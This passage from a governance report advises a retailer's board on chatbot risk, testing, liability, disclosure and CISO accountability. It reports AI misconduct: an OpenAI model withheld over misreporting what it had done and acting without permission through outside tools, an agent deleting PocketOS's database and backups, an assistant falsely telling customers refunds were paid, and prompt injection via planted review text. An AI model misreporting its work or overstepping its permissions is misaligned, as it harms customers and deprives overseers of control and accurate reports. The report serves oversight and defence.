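Testers can also run short of time. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate. Mother Jones reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. The retailer should ask an outside firm how many days its people will spend on the test and how much of the report they will check themselves.

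### A launch that OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, says researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was better at finishing long tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily.

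OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has launched products in the past. Dropping a flagship model then was probably expensive, which is some evidence that the test results mattered. But that explanation comes from OpenAI, which also had reasons to want to look careful. It had faced a summer of criticism over the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman had just joined calls for slower AI development.

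OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and an internal Safety Advisory Group helps recommend what is acceptable. The framework deals with catastrophes, such as one incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The reported faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were more ordinary, so a different standard probably stopped the release. The retailer also needs written standards for ordinary failures, such as a rule that the assistant must not tell a customer it has paid a refund unless the payment records show it.

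Pre-launch testing misses systems that never launch. Many of the publicly known incidents involving OpenAI's agents came from internal models that the company never meant to release, according to Mint. Jain told Reuters that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, but said the "extremely high bar" applies when it ships to users (The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*). The retailer could make the same mistake if it tests its customer assistant carefully but lets a half-finished staff agent connect to the live inventory system.

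### Three dismissals and two accounts

OpenAI said on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the week before. The company says an investigation found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the decisions "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press report in ABC News, 2026).

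Korbak gives a different account. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says OpenAI explained the firing only verbally, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR without saying what was wrong with it, and that "talking to METR was my job." Korbak believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

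*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the Journal's later account in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher METR had contracted for the investigation. Company security staff looked at their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, a messaging app. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, Balesni says OpenAI had authorised the contact, and all three deny sharing confidential information. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the press. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave was that Wang had opened an executive's email, which Wang calls an accident and reported at once. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't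 the problem.

OpenAI also says it found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, but it has not said what the breach was. An outsider can't tell who is right. The researchers may have broken a rule, and some managers may also have been glad to have a reason to fire them.

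Whichever account is true, OpenAI's staff seem to have been unsure how they were allowed to talk to an outside tester. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes the researchers' letter, which asks the company to explain this clearly. Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, but it could not settle this dispute, because OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for something else.

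The retailer can avoid much of this by writing a single page before an outside test begins. The page should name the staff who will deal with the testers, the channel they will use, the information they may share and the person who will settle doubtful cases in writing. If a manager later wants to discipline one of those staff over contact with the testers, the general counsel should review the proposal first, and the head of the tested product should have no say.

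### Who acts on the findings

The head of customer service approves the retailer's launches. Testers need a rule that a severe finding delays the launch until the engineers have fixed it and the testers have tried the attack again, or until someone with the authority accepts the risk in writing. With that rule, they don't need a veto. The retailer should define "severe" before the test. A tester opening another customer's order would certainly count.

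An outside firm should send its report to the CISO, the head of customer service and internal audit at the same time. Managers can attach a reply, but they shouldn't see a draft that the other recipients don't. This matters most for the CISO, because the report may criticise the CISO's filters.

Directors don't need the whole report, but they do need a list of the severe findings that nobody has fixed, because many stay open. In figures Cobalt published in 2026, 32 percent of findings in LLM applications were high risk, compared with 12 percent across all the applications it covered. Companies had fixed only 38 percent of the high-risk LLM findings, the lowest share for any type of application. Cobalt's technology chief, quoted in TechIntelPro's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year*, blames this largely on flaws in the models themselves, which security staff often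 can't fix. A company may still have limited the damage from an unfixed flaw by other means, so the retailer's list has a column for that.

| Unresolved finding | Days open | What limits the harm now | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sometimes says it has paid a refund when it hasn't | 41 | Staff correct it when a customer complains | Vendor |
| A staff agent can delete supplier records | 12 | Nothing | Chief information officer |
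| Text planted in a product review can change the assistant's replies | 130 | The order and payment systems refuse anything outside their limits | Nobody can fully fix it, so the head of customer service has accepted it until March |

The directors should spend their time on the staff agent finding, even though it has been open for only 12 days and the oldest finding looks the worst. Nothing prevents the agent from accessing the records.

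### How many companies test, and who has to

The survey evidence is thin. Kiteworks, a data security company, surveyed 225 security, IT and risk leaders across ten industries for its 2026 forecast. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reports that only 6 percent of the education organisations surveyed had red teamed their AI. If the ten industries were equally represented, about 22 respondents came from education, and 6 percent of them would be one or two organisations.

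Other figures are higher. ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws* cites a study by Applause, which sells software testing, that found a third of organisations used red team testing when developing applications. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports that 28 percent of organisations had done a full security assessment specific to AI. Directors should ask who paid for each survey and how many companies answered. The surveys also asked different questions, so the figures can't show whether testing is becoming more common.

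Testing a chatbot by attacking it is so loosely defined that a company whose staff once spent an afternoon trying to make the chatbot swear could honestly say it had done so. Figures on how often companies repeat their tests are harder to find but would be more useful, since a company that tested once two years ago probably tested a model that the vendor has since replaced.

The clearest legal duty to test falls on the companies that make the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published policies. This covers firms like OpenAI, but not normally a retailer that rents a chatbot built on their models. In the US, NIST's guidance on red teaming is voluntary.

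A retailer with customers in Europe has a more general obligation to test. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies that handle personal data to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing their security measures. The article doesn't mention chatbots or red teams, but an assistant that can open customers' orders is handling personal data. The retailer would find it hard to justify testing its website every year and never testing the assistant.

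## What the company and its directors answer for

Testing makes a chatbot less likely to harm customers, but some failures will get through, and a harmed customer will usually claim against the company whose name is on the chat window. The best-known ruling on such a claim involved one passenger and less than a thousand Canadian dollars.

### A wrong answer about a bereavement fare

The facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. That was wrong, and the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid about $1,640 for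 return flights from Vancouver to Toronto, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent months arguing by email. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The case's best-known phrase, "a separate legal entity", was tribunal member Christopher Rivers's description of what that argument amounted to, not the airline's own wording. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

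To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them misleading information, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on its website. Rivers found that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of the site over another, or why they should have to double-check. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

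The ruling binds no other court. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares the tribunal to Ontario's Small Claims Court. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, between a passenger without a lawyer and an airline represented by an employee, and two addition errors left the award about $20 too low. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show whether an LLM wrote the answer. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them, which leaves open whether a well-drafted warning would have protected it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) treats the decision as an incremental development of the law on automated tools. That seems right, since Rivers applied an old rule about careless statements, and it makes the same result more likely elsewhere.

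Later rulings have depended heavily on the facts. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and OpenAI warned users that answers could be wrong. The same month, a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims against Character Technologies proceed over a chatbot's alleged role in her son's suicide.

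Moffatt's case also differs on reliance from that of the person who tricked a car dealership's chatbot into "selling" a Tahoe. Moffatt asked an ordinary question and believed the ordinary answer he got. Someone who manipulates a chatbot into making an absurd offer would struggle to show that they reasonably relied on it.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred companies in civil suits from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it applies to the model provider, the software vendor and the retailer.

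Under ordinary injury law, a defendant can sometimes escape liability if an independent force breaks the chain between its conduct and the harm. Lawmakers wanted to prevent a company from claiming that its chatbot was that force, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the change "narrow but targeted". A company can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the blame.

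Suppose an attacker gets the retailer's assistant to reveal a Californian's address, and the Californian sues the retailer. The retailer would do better to show that the vendor's filter should have stopped the attack than to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because OWASP has ranked prompt injection first among LLM risks three times running. To show this, the retailer needs the filter's logs and a contract that makes the vendor responsible for the filter.

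### What a listed company must tell investors

A company whose shares trade in the US may also have to disclose the failure publicly. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted two disclosure rules. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports, requires companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires them to describe each year how they manage and oversee cyber risk.

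An incident is legally material if a reasonable shareholder would very probably give it weight when deciding whether to invest. The SEC (2023) declined to set a dollar threshold in the release that explains the rules, because damage to a company's reputation or customer relationships can matter to investors before anyone can estimate the loss in dollars. The retailer's $2 million loss limit therefore can't settle whether an incident is material.

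The four days run from the decision, not the discovery, which gives a company a reason to decide slowly. The SEC requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay". A company would break that rule by postponing a committee meeting beyond the usual time, or by changing its criteria for escalating an incident in order to put off the decision. It also can't wait to learn the full extent of the damage if it already knows enough to judge, because it can file what it has and amend the form later. It doesn't have to publish technical details that would hamper its response, which matters for a prompt injection weakness that it can only partly fix.

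In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the small bank group CB Financial Services disclosed that it had learned on 5 May 2026 of an internal incident in which customer information went through an unauthorised AI application. The information included names, social security numbers and dates of birth. Two days later the company judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, although it expected no material effect on its finances. It filed the report on 11 May, two business days before the deadline.

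Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, calls this the first Item 1.05 filing triggered by unauthorised use of an AI tool instead of an outside attack. Several plaintiffs' law firms had already announced investigations. CB's market value was about $174 million, and a much larger bank might have decided differently about the same records. The SEC expects such differences because materiality depends on the company as well as the incident.

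### Whether a leaked system prompt is material

The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident includes accidental exposure and events on systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so a leak from a vendor's chatbot platform counts. A leaked system prompt could therefore qualify, but few leaked prompts would matter to an investor. The table gives the author's view of how the test would apply to the invented retailer, assuming it is listed.

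| What happened | Is it an incident? | Is it likely to be material? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posts the assistant's instructions online and reaches no data | Probably | No |
| One user opens 41 other customers' orders | Yes | No, for a large retailer |
| Many users exploit the same fault and open 400,000 customers' orders over several months | Yes, as one series | Probably, even if each user opened only a few |
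| The leaked prompt contains a database password, and the logs can't show whether anyone copied the customer records | Yes | Quite possibly, and the retailer can't wait for certainty before deciding |

The third row matters most for chatbots. The SEC's definition covers "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", and the SEC gives the example of several attackers exploiting the same weakness. A company that assesses each conversation separately might therefore never find anything material.

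The answer could also depend on the business. A prompt might be material by itself if it contains a pricing method that a small listed software company depends on, while a prompt containing the retailer's tone of voice and returns policy would not be.

An incident that investors don't need to hear about may still require letters to customers. Wilson Sonsini notes that most US states set deadlines of 30 to 90 days for notifying people after a breach. States differ on which data trigger the duty, and names, addresses and orders alone often don't. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives a company 72 hours to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The 41 customers may therefore have to be notified in some places but not in others, so the general counsel needs the list.

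### The yearly account, and the campaign to repeal it

eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* requires a listed company to describe the board's oversight of cyber threats, name any responsible committee, and explain how that committee learns about the risks. The company must also describe management's role and relevant expertise. It should address whether it has a way to identify threats from outside suppliers, which would include a chatbot vendor.

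The rule doesn't mention chatbots, but a retailer that discloses that its audit committee gets quarterly briefings should make sure those briefings cover its chatbot. Otherwise a true sentence about cyber oversight could mislead investors about one of the company's riskier systems.

The SEC dropped a proposal to make companies disclose which directors have cyber expertise. It reasoned that directors with broad experience of risk often oversee management well without specialist knowledge. The non-expert directors interviewed by Lowry and colleagues held a similar view, but most of the specialists in that study disagreed.

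Five banking trade associations asked the SEC on 10 April 2026 to rescind or significantly narrow both rules, according to the legal blog Free Writings. They argue that no other risk has a standalone disclosure rule like Item 106. They also argue, according to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, that confidential reports to bank regulators already give the government what it needs without showing attackers that a company is vulnerable. If banks reported only to regulators, investors would not learn of a serious breach. In 2023 the SEC considered the danger of alerting attackers and judged that investors' need for timely information outweighed it, partly because people who know of an unannounced breach can trade on it.

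The SEC's current leadership may see it differently. LexBlog's *Updated SEC Rulemaking Agenda Published* (2026) lists a proposal to "rationalize" company disclosures, planned for October 2026. National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* named cybersecurity as one topic the proposal might cover. On 23 November, A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) reported that an apparent line-by-line review of Regulation S-K was still under way. A repeal would need a formal proposal, a comment period and a final vote, so a listed company should expect both rules to apply to its next annual report.

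### Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware

Shareholders may also accuse the directors of failing to supervise, which Wilson Sonsini mentions as a risk after incidents like CB's. The leading test comes from the courts of Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate. The 1996 *Caremark* decision set out the test, and the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about the company's central risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

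These claims rarely succeed because shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and must do so with specific facts at the start of the case. Because they are suing on the company's behalf, they must also first persuade the court that the board can't fairly decide whether to sue. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

Some claims against directors do survive a motion to dismiss. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee, schedule or procedure for hearing about food safety. After a similar claim over the 737 MAX crashes also survived, Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

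Cybersecurity claims have been less successful. Shareholders of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to reach its customers, alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack became public. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. The directors had delegated the subject to committees, which was poor oversight at worst, and the company had not broken a law that required particular defences. The court doubted that directors could be liable under *Caremark* for failing to manage an ordinary business risk, rather than for letting the company break the law.

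That distinction makes some chatbot warnings riskier for directors to ignore than others. If the retailer's assistant pays $300,000 in false refunds, the directors have probably made a bad business decision. If the general counsel tells them in writing that the assistant is exposing customer records in breach of privacy law, and they leave it running without discussing it, they come much closer to conduct that *Caremark* covers.

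### What the minutes should show

Shareholders can ask to inspect a company's records before they sue. Delaware narrowed that right in March 2025, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so those will often be the evidence on both sides. After the retailer's incident, a useful minute might read:

> The audit committee considered a request to restore order lookup on Friday, before the repair. The CISO reported that one user had opened 41 other customers' orders, and estimated that restoring the tool would cause losses at a rate of $2.5 million to $5 million a year, above the board's limit of $2 million. The head of customer service argued that four weeks without it would cost $160,000. A director asked whether customers could check orders by phone in the meantime, and the head of customer service said they could. The committee refused the request. The general counsel will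 report on Monday about notifying the 41 customers. Internal audit will test the repair before the tool returns.

This minute records a warning, a question, a decision and who has to do what next. "The committee received a cybersecurity update" would prove only that a meeting took place. The minute would also help the directors if they had granted the request, because courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and on proper information. But recording a follow-up that nobody completes is worse than recording none, because the record proves that the directors knew about the risk.

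### Duties in the European Union

European law puts some of these duties directly on the people who run a company. The rules most relevant to chatbots differ in whom they cover.

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, a cybersecurity directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health and online marketplaces | Management must approve and oversee security measures and take training, and can be liable for breaches | Member states had to pass national laws by October 2024, and many were late |
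| DORA, a regulation on digital resilience | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Management bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk | In force since January 2025 |
| AI Act | Companies that make or use AI | Depends on the use, with no general duty of oversight for boards | In stages |

A retailer that sells only its own goods probably falls outside NIS2, but one that lets other sellers trade on its website may be covered as an online marketplace. It would then have 24 hours to send an early warning of a significant incident, 72 hours for a fuller notification and a month for a final report. Under DORA, financial firms remain fully responsible for services they buy in, so a bank can't pass its responsibility to a chatbot vendor.

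The AI Act's heaviest duties on deployers apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job or loan applicants. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. A chatbot that answers questions about sofas isn't normally high-risk. But if the retailer used one to screen job applicants, deleting conversations after 90 days, as it plans to, would probably be too soon. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so the retailer's lawyers should confirm the current date before it launches such a tool.

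An ordinary customer chatbot faces lighter requirements. Since August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A retailer that builds a chatbot and runs it under its own name may count as the provider. Since February 2025, companies have also had to make sure that staff know enough about the AI they use, although the Commission has proposed softening this duty.

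### What large companies disclose

EY, the accounting and consulting firm, reviewed the 2025 filings of 80 Fortune 100 companies and published the results that October. It found that 48 percent cited AI risk as part of the board's oversight, up from 16 percent a year earlier, and 40 percent had assigned AI to at least one board committee, up from 11 percent.

These figures count only what companies wrote, so a board that discussed AI in 2024 without mentioning it would seem to have started later. They also cover some of the largest companies in the US, whose lawyers read one another's filings. The retailer's directors could still use them to anticipate investors' questions. If 40 percent of companies that size can name the committee responsible for AI, investors may soon ask the retailer to name its own.

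### What insurance may not pay for

The retailer's existing insurance may not pay for a chatbot's mistakes, because some insurers have begun to exclude them. Verisk, which supplies standard wording to US insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A company would normally turn to that kind of policy if a chatbot's advice injured a customer. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted broader wording for several types of policy, including those that protect directors, that excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. If the retailer's policy had that wording, its directors might have to pay for their own defence in a *Caremark* suit over the assistant.

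Other insurers sell the missing cover. Coalition extended its cyber policies to security failures involving AI in 2024. In April 2025 Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. These products are new, and there have been too few claims to judge how readily insurers will pay.

The retailer's broker should compare its insurance policies with the incidents the retailer has already had. The person who opened the 41 orders signed in with their own password, so a cyber policy that covers only "unauthorised access" might not cover that incident. It might not cover Moffatt's case either, because no attacker was involved, and $812 would be far below what a large company normally pays itself before insurance starts. If the same wrong answer had reached 5,000 passengers, the bill would have been about $4 million.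 Before renewal, the retailer should ask the insurer in writing whether it would treat losses like these as one claim or 5,000, because the retailer might have to pay the whole amount itself if the claims were separate.

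## What the CISO answers for

When a chatbot fails, customers claim against the company, and shareholders may sue its directors. The CISO seldom pays those claims, but can lose their job, face a regulator or, in rare cases, stand trial. These outcomes are often all called "CISO liability", although different people decide each one, using different tests.

| | Who decides | What they have to show | What the CISO can lose |
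|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | The chief executive, sometimes with the board | Often nothing beyond what the employment contract requires | Job, bonus and reputation |
| Civil and regulatory | A regulator, then a judge or jury if nobody settles | Usually that the CISO more likely than not broke a law | Money, and sometimes the right to be an officer of a listed company |
| Criminal | Prosecutors and a jury | A crime, beyond reasonable doubt | Liberty, or a clean record |

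Of the penalties a CISO can face, dismissal requires the least proof. Most US states let an employer dismiss someone without showing any fault, so a chief executive who wants to be seen to act can replace a CISO who did everything right. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, writes that after an AI failure boards ask who approved the system, who was overseeing it and why people missed the warning signs, and rarely focus on the technical cause. The answers to all three questions can reflect badly on a CISO who broke no law.

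### What surveys show about worry and ownership

In Splunk's survey of 650 CISOs in July and August 2025, 78 percent said they were concerned about personal liability for security incidents, up from 56 percent a year earlier. They had reason to worry, because a US appeals court had upheld a security chief's criminal conviction that March and the SEC was still suing another security chief. The SEC dropped that case in November, so a survey today might find less concern.

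Splunk also found that 96 percent of the CISOs were responsible for AI governance and risk management, and called them the "de facto AI policy leaders" of their organisations. But it describes CISOs vetting proposed uses of AI on committees with other departments, and a CISO with one seat on such a committee could truthfully claim to be responsible. Many heads of customer service might also have said they were responsible for their chatbots if Splunk had asked them.

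An op-ed in Infosecurity Magazine cites a 2026 survey by Fastly, which sells web delivery and security services, but doesn't give the number of respondents or the survey dates. In 73 percent of organisations, the CISO is ultimately accountable when a breach occurs. Several teams share the work of managing an incident, with IT operations involved at 69 percent of organisations and cybersecurity teams at 64 percent. Forty-three percent said ownership was clear, and the same share said it wasn't.

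These answers can all be true at once. A company may be sure it will blame the CISO and still not know who can switch off the chatbot at 2 a.m.

Half of the organisations that Fastly calls "AI-first" lacked clear accountability structures, compared with 23 percent of the others. The AI-first group also took longer to recover from incidents (6.8 months against 3.9) and was far more likely to report that attackers had exploited its AI in the most recent incident (44 percent against 6). The op-ed treats these figures as a reason to fix governance. They may be, but companies that use more AI also have more of it for attackers to exploit, and rapid change may cause both unclear ownership and slow recovery.

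Vendor surveys like these show what people in the field believe and fear, but they can't show how often companies punish a CISO or whether clear ownership prevents harm. A board can learn more in an afternoon by asking its CISO, its chief information officer (CIO) and the head of customer service to write down separately who answers for the chatbot, then comparing what they wrote.

### Who should own the risk

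Directors who ask who owns AI risk often get no clear answer. CPO Magazine's *AI Risk Has an Ownership Problem* lists security, IT, legal, product, compliance and the business units as candidates, and concludes that in many companies the owner is "everyone, which means no one." The main proposals are easier to judge against two incidents. The invented retailer's leaked prompt showed that only a written rule kept customers from seeing one another's orders. At PocketOS, an agent using a token with excessive permissions deleted the company's database and its backups.

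Gentile, who runs the security consultancy CISOSHARE, argues that security must lead on AI or organisations "will stumble into risks they cannot contain." Gentile sells security advice, but the argument has strengths. Prompt injection is an attack, and the CISO's department is the only one that deals with attacks every day. CISOs also see every chatbot in the company, while each business owner sees only one. The PocketOS case supports this view, since what a token can access and where a backup is stored are ordinary security matters that a head of sales would be unlikely to check.

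The leaked prompt fits less well. The retailer's CISO could work out what the leak exposed, but only engineers under the CIO could add the missing check to the order system, and only the business could say whether it could manage without order lookup for four weeks. Security teams also make mistakes. Stephen Vintz, co-chief executive of the security company Tenable, describes an internal AI agent that the security team had set up wrongly, which let thousands of employees retrieve financial models and strategy documents they weren't meant to see (ITPro, *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious*). If that team also owned the risk, nobody outside it would have had the job of checking its work.

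One reason to hold the business owner responsible is that people take more care with risks they have to answer for. An owner who can pass the blame to security has little reason to refuse an extra tool for the chatbot. After the leak, the head of customer service could weigh $40,000 a week in lost convenience against the danger, but also wanted order lookup back that Friday, before the repair. This is why the business owner must not be able to override the board's loss limit. The case for holding the owner responsible is weaker for PocketOS, because an owner can answer for letting an agent work near the live database but is unlikely to know what a particular token allows.

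**Several owners, by type of risk.** Reco, a security vendor, assigns data exposure and excessive permissions to the CISO, and unreliable answers to the leader whose process they affect. It assigns regulatory duties to the general counsel, privacy to a chief privacy officer, outside AI suppliers to procurement with the CISO, and systems that can spend money to the chief financial officer. This is sensible for prevention, because each risk goes to someone who understands it. But the retailer's leak involved customer data, a vendor, a possible duty to notify and a published refund limit, so under Reco's scheme five executives would each be responsible for part of one incident, and none would be responsible for deciding to switch the tool off.

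A chief AI officer who works on AI full time can apply one rule to all 11 of the retailer's chatbots and agents, and can keep track of unfamiliar legal risks. ISACA gives the example of "algorithmic disgorgement", a penalty that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The penalty can require a company to delete entire models and the data behind them. A committee brings in departments that technology staff overlook. In Deloitte's survey of technology leaders, only 11 percent called legal, compliance and risk critical to achieving their objectives.

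Before launch, a good committee might have asked why the retailer's assistant used a single database account for every customer, and a committee at PocketOS might have asked where the backups were. Neither committee would have been much use once the damage had started. A chief AI officer can act faster, but usually doesn't control the order system or the cloud accounts. Many companies also expect the chief AI officer to spread the use of AI, which gives that person the same conflict of interest as the business owner.

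TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports experts' view that a CISO's authority must match the CISO's accountability. The Infosecurity Magazine op-ed recommends that boards ask whether the company gave the CISO the means to deal with a risk, and who accepted the risk if the company put off the work. By this standard, whoever had the authority answers for the leaked prompt: the CIO for the missing check, the head of customer service for launching without it, and the CISO for not spotting it or not saying so.

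The principle works well after an incident, but it doesn't settle who should have had the authority. Executives can also use it as an excuse, since nearly all of them lack some power that would have helped. A CISO who could have phoned the audit committee's chair but didn't can't fairly complain of having had no authority.

Deloitte calls it "increasingly unrealistic" to expect one function to own technology risk from end to end, and both incidents support that. Under the split proposed for the retailer, the CISO answers for a fairly short list, including whether the filters run as agreed, whether someone reads the records, whether the order to stop comes promptly, and whether the CISO's statements about the controls are true. Lawsuits and prosecutions have mostly been about those statements.

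### Joseph Sullivan and the Uber breach

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the best-known criminal case against a security executive in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025). A hacker stole data on tens of thousands of Uber drivers in 2014, and the FTC opened an investigation into the company's security. In 2015, Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor in a computer crime unit, as chief security officer. He testified to the FTC about encryption and supervised at least two of Uber's official statements to the agency.

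In October 2016 hackers got in much as before, using keys they found in Uber's code. They downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of some 600,000 people. Sullivan and a group of colleagues tracked the hackers down and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research and omitted the download.

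Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that Uber encrypted this kind of data, although the theft had just shown otherwise. He told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He didn't tell the general counsel, but told other employees that he had. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded no data, and left out how many people the breach affected and how much Uber had paid. Khosrowshahi found out, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

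A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious crime and concealing it from the authorities. Prosecutors sought a prison sentence, but the judge sentenced him to probation.

Sullivan's appeal failed on 13 March 2025. He had argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The judges didn't need to decide whether someone without such a duty can commit this crime by keeping quiet, because a jury that found he withheld information to obstruct the FTC must also have found that he caused Uber to break its own duty to disclose. A CISO therefore can't count on the defence that telling the regulator was the legal department's job.

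Sullivan also argued that the agreement had retroactively made the hackers' access lawful. The court held that access must be authorised when it happens. It reasoned that otherwise hackers could take the data and then demand immunity as part of the ransom.

Sullivan, however, says in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that 31 other employees knew of the incident as it unfolded, including Kalanick and two in-house lawyers, one of whom managed the FTC case, and that none of them suggested telling the agency. According to the petition, the trial judge called the response "a very successful effort" that kept the data from spreading, and described the payment as part of solving the problem, not "an act of a coverup". The same judge had already refused to overturn the verdict.

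Sullivan has a point that many people kept quiet and only he stood trial. His claim that prosecutors never showed that he lied to the FTC is harder to accept, because the appeals court wrote that he approved statements the breach had contradicted.

The petition asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether judges must tell juries that the conduct needs a "nexus", a direct enough link, to the agency's proceeding. Federal appeals courts covering New York and Chicago require such a link, and the prosecution eventually agreed that the law requires one. The Ninth Circuit said the standard instructions already imply it. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 29 June 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026), so the conviction stands and the lower courts still disagree about the instruction.

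### Timothy Brown and SolarWinds

On 30 October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, in a case concerning the breach the company had disclosed in December 2020. The shareholders' suit against the directors over the same breach had already failed.

On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed the claims that SolarWinds had misled investors in its securities filings and that its system for deciding what to disclose had failed (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). He also rejected the SEC's attempt to treat weak cybersecurity as a failure of "internal accounting controls", a legal term for the checks that keep a company's books accurate.

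The claims that survived concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website. The SEC alleged that the statement described strong passwords and tight access limits while internal documents described much weaker practices. A CISO who reviews the annual report but not the website can therefore miss statements that lead to legal claims.

No court ruled on whether the allegations were true. The SEC (2025) agreed with the defendants on 20 November 2025 to dismiss the case with prejudice, so it can't sue them again on the same claims. It said it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The dismissal ended the case against Brown after just over two years, but it gives other CISOs no rule to rely on.

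### The order against Drizly's chief executive

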